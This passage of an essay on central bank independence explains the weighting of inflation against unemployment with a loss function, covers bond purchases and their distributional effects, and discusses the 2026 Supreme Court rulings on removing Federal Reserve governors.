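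Van 't Klooster says the ECB and the Fed both read their mandates as calling for "flexible inflation targeting". They try to keep inflation between about 1 and 3 per cent over a few years, but they let it move outside that range if bringing it back at once would reduce employment or output too much. The two banks' policies are therefore more alike than their legal mandates.

### The weight on unemployment

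Economists often describe this choice with a loss function, a formula for how bad an outcome is. The bank tries to make the loss as small as possible. A simple version is

$$L = (\pi - \pi^*)^2 + \lambda(u - u^*)^2$$

Here π is inflation, π* is the inflation target, u is unemployment, and u* is the lowest unemployment the economy can sustain. The weight on unemployment is λ (lambda). Because the gaps are squared, missing a target by two points counts as four times as bad as missing it by one.

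Suppose an oil shortage has raised prices and put some people out of work. The inflation target is 2 per cent, and everyone on the Fed's committee thinks u* is 4 per cent. They also agree on next year's forecast. If they hold the interest rate, inflation will be 4 per cent and unemployment 5 per cent. If they raise it, inflation will be 3 per cent and unemployment 6 per cent. The loss from holding is (4 − 2)² + λ(5 − 4)², or 4 + λ. The loss from raising is (3 − 2)² + λ(6 − 4)², or 1 + 4λ.

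| λ | Loss from holding | Loss from raising | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | Raise |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | Hold |

A committee member who sets λ at 0.5 will vote to raise the rate, and one who sets it at 2 will vote to hold. Neither has made a mistake in economics or broken the law. The difference of one percentage point in unemployment is about 1.7 million people in the United States.

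Choosing λ means settling a question of priority, much as choosing the number of raises per lost job does, and Congress hasn't made that choice. The European ranking, taken literally, sets λ at zero and uses unemployment only to break ties. That would settle the example, but it would also require the bank to raise rates even if unemployment were going to reach 15 per cent. Hardly any central banker would do that, and once the bank makes exceptions, somebody has to decide how bad unemployment must be to justify one.

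Weighting the two goals equally isn't neutral, because the effect depends on what the bank measures. If each extra point of unemployment goes with two points of lost output, an economist who gives inflation and output equal weight has in effect set λ at 4. In the example, she would vote to hold, while a colleague who gives inflation and unemployment equal weight could vote either way.

The shape of the formula is also a choice. Because it squares the gap between unemployment and u*, unemployment of 3 per cent counts as being as bad as 5 per cent when u* is 4. In 2020 the Fed announced that it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum instead of "deviations", so that low unemployment alone would not be a reason to raise rates. It dropped the word "shortfalls" in 2025. The Fed made both changes under the same mandate from Congress.

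Outsiders usually can't infer a member's λ from her vote. If she expects a higher interest rate to push unemployment to 7 per cent instead of 6, her loss from raising is 1 + 9λ, and she will vote to hold even if her λ is only 0.5. A president who demands lower rates may likewise have a different forecast, care more about jobs or want the economy to boom before an election.

### Whether credibility requires a particular weight

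A defender of central banks could say that the credibility argument settles λ after all. Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation reduces unemployment by one point, and that a government wants unemployment to be k points lower than the economy can sustain. The target u* in its loss function is then too low by k. Once unions and employers expect the government to act on this wish, inflation settles at

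$$\pi = \pi^* + \lambda k$$

If λ is 1 and k is 2, inflation is 4 per cent instead of 2, and unemployment is no lower than before. The government stops there because another surprise would do as much harm by raising inflation as good by creating jobs. If λ were 0.5, inflation would be only 3 per cent.

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff concluded that a country may do better to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does (one with a lower λ). But he also showed that the banker shouldn't care only about inflation, because she would then let far too many people lose their jobs in an oil shortage. This is an unusual argument for giving power to people with unrepresentative values, because it relies on the public's own priorities, which are better served by a banker who doesn't share them.

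Blinder thought central bankers could avoid excess inflation more simply, by no longer trying to push unemployment below the level the economy can sustain. He said the ones he knew had already stopped. Inflation then settles at the target however much weight the bank gives to unemployment. The bank still has to choose that weight when something like an oil shortage raises both inflation and unemployment, but it can choose a high one without losing control of prices.

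If Blinder is right, a bank can keep its promise about inflation with many different values of λ, so credibility doesn't show which value is best or that the bank should be the one to choose it. Kydland and Prescott described the temptation to change a decision after people have agreed on their wages. A legislature that set λ in advance, for good times and bad, would not have to give in to that temptation. It might still change λ before an election, but voters and investors would at least see the change.

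### What bond purchases added

The formula treats everybody's inflation and unemployment alike. This simplification was tolerable while central banks mostly set short-term interest rates, because the effects of those rates spread through the whole economy and are hard to trace. According to van ’t Klooster, these effects don't consistently favour any one group.

After the financial crisis of 2008, short-term interest rates in many countries fell close to zero, and central banks could hardly cut them further. They began buying bonds in large quantities to lower long-term rates, a policy called quantitative easing. By the end of 2018 the ECB had spent €2.6 trillion, mostly on government bonds. The purchases raised the price of financial assets, most of which belong to the richest 5 per cent of households.

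The purchases didn't necessarily make poor people worse off. If the purchases prevented a deeper recession, they also saved the jobs of many people who own no bonds or shares. But a central bank's loss function contains only averages for the whole country, so the bank can't use it to weigh those jobs against the added wealth of the rich.

Suppose a central bank could buy government bonds, buy company bonds or, as some economists have proposed, send money to every citizen, and it expects the same inflation and unemployment from each. The loss is then also the same, whatever the value of λ. But the choice would decide whether taxpayers, particular companies or ordinary households gained most, and a mandate that covers only prices and jobs gives no reason to prefer one option over another.

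The ECB's purchases of company bonds raised this problem. The national central banks that did the buying favoured oil and gas companies in Spain and Italy and car makers in Germany. They also bought bonds from the luxury firm LVMH, the airline Ryanair and an Austrian gambling company. An early count found no renewable energy firms. Officials could say they were only buying what was for sale, since companies with large factories and pipelines issue a lot of bonds. But the purchases lowered borrowing costs for some heavy polluters while European governments were trying to cut emissions.

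In 2022 the ECB decided to tilt its purchases towards companies with better climate records. It could justify this under its secondary goal, because the aims of the European Union include "the sustainable development of the Earth". But those aims also include peace and cultural diversity, and the treaty doesn't rank them. A bank that may pursue any of them has to decide which matter most, and training in monetary economics does little to help it decide.

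### When a government may delegate these choices

The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that a central bank answerable only to itself had no place in American life. Van 't Klooster rejects the general principle behind this view, that elected politicians must always be able to reverse the political decisions of unelected experts. He argues that there are too few elected politicians to make every such decision, and that many of them know they lack the time and knowledge to do it well. His main objection is that the principle would limit democracy, because it would override voters who want an independent central bank and a parliament that creates one.

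He thinks a government may delegate even moral choices if it can justify doing so by its own aims. It has to weigh the control it gives up against the improvement in policy it expects. He thinks the old arguments for independence fit this test but no longer work for the ECB. In his view, governments now give up control over powerful tools that can favour particular countries and firms, and central bankers have no special skill in using them for such purposes. He therefore wants democratic reform of central banks, not their abolition.

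This avoids the charge of incoherence, but it changes the source of the bankers' authority. When the Fed's committee picks a value of λ, its authority comes from Congress, and its members don't have to know the right number. Van 't Klooster's test also works better where a government can take the power back. Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate with an ordinary law, but changing the ECB's takes a treaty amendment that every member state must accept, so Portuguese voters who dislike the ECB's priorities can't change its mandate just by electing a new government.

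Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is stricter. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argues that a legislature should give a task to an independent agency only under certain conditions. These are the main ones:

- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency is meeting it.
- The public's views about the goal are fairly stable.
- Politicians would find it hard to stick to the goal themselves.
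- The agency's tools work, and outside experts can judge how it uses them.
- The agency won't have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

He also wants the legislature to decide in advance how far the agency may go in an emergency.

Ordinary interest rate decisions meet most of these conditions. Blinder's tax agency would probably fail the last one, and so would a central bank that chose which industries to support. The choice of λ is harder to judge because it's unclear whether it counts as "big". Tucker could reply that a central bank can't change unemployment permanently, so its choices only affect how a country gets through bad years. This is reasonable if the same people don't lose each time. But workers who lose their jobs in a recession often earn less for many years, and those with the least education tend to lose their jobs first.

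Peter Dietsch, in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019), thinks a condition like Tucker's last one would rule out central bank independence altogether. Monetary policy now affects who gets what so much that a central bank can't avoid choices about distribution, so a government that enforced the condition would have to end the bank's independence and lose the credibility that comes with it. Dietsch thinks this would be just as bad as letting the bank make those choices unchecked, so he looks for institutions that could manage the conflict.

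The bank could publish who gains and loses from its purchases, so that parliament can adjust taxes to compensate the losers. The bank could then concentrate on inflation and jobs. This arrangement has the weakness of the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the losers benefit only if parliament pays them. It also wouldn't help with the climate, since a tax refund doesn't undo the emissions from a new pipeline.

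### The fight over the Federal Reserve

In the United States, the dispute over central bank independence is now mainly about who can remove the central bank's officials. The president appoints the Federal Reserve's seven governors with the Senate's approval, and they vote on interest rates together with five heads of regional reserve banks. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

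In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. A federal housing official had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed, to get cheaper mortgages. She denies committing fraud. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. A district court blocked the removal in September 2025, and an appeals court left that order in place.

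On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court did the same by five votes to four. In *Trump v. Cook*, the majority held that Cook should have had notice of the evidence and a chance to reply. It rejected the government's claim that courts can't review a president's reasons, and it said that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. Otherwise, a president could use any past misstep as an excuse to replace a governor, and governors would have this in mind when they voted. But the majority didn't decide whether the allegations against Cook would amount to cause if true.

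The same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of most other independent agencies at will. The Fed is so far the only exception, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. The majority justified this by comparing the Fed to the early national banks, which Congress had also protected from political control. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* concludes that the majority treated the Fed differently because the justices judged, as a matter of policy, that presidential control of interest rates would do unacceptable harm.

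The White House has since tried to meet the Court's conditions. In October it set up a committee of inquiry of Trump's chief economic adviser and two of his other appointees. In November both sides asked the district court to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). Later that month Cook refused to attend the hearing, which Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’* (2026) reports is due on 14 December. Her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, and ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that officials have threatened to go ahead without her.

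Trump has had more success choosing the Fed's chair than changing its policy. His nominee, Kevin Warsh, replaced Jerome Powell in 2026, after the Justice Department dropped a criminal investigation of Powell. Kuttner's *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady* (2026) reports that the Fed's committee voted 12–0 in June against the rate cut Trump had demanded. Two weeks later, Warsh said the Fed would stay independent and bring inflation down, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence* (2026).

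The Supreme Court's majority argued that independence helps the Fed pursue all its goals, because governments often prefer short-term gains to long-term growth. That is a good reason to stop a president from firing governors over an interest rate decision, but it doesn't show how the governors should choose when inflation and unemployment are both too high. The majority wrote that any change to the Fed's protection must come from Congress. Congress could also rank the Fed's goals or give them rough weights, and still leave each interest rate decision to the committee. But, as with laws on pollution, members of Congress would find it much easier to agree on vague goals than on a number.
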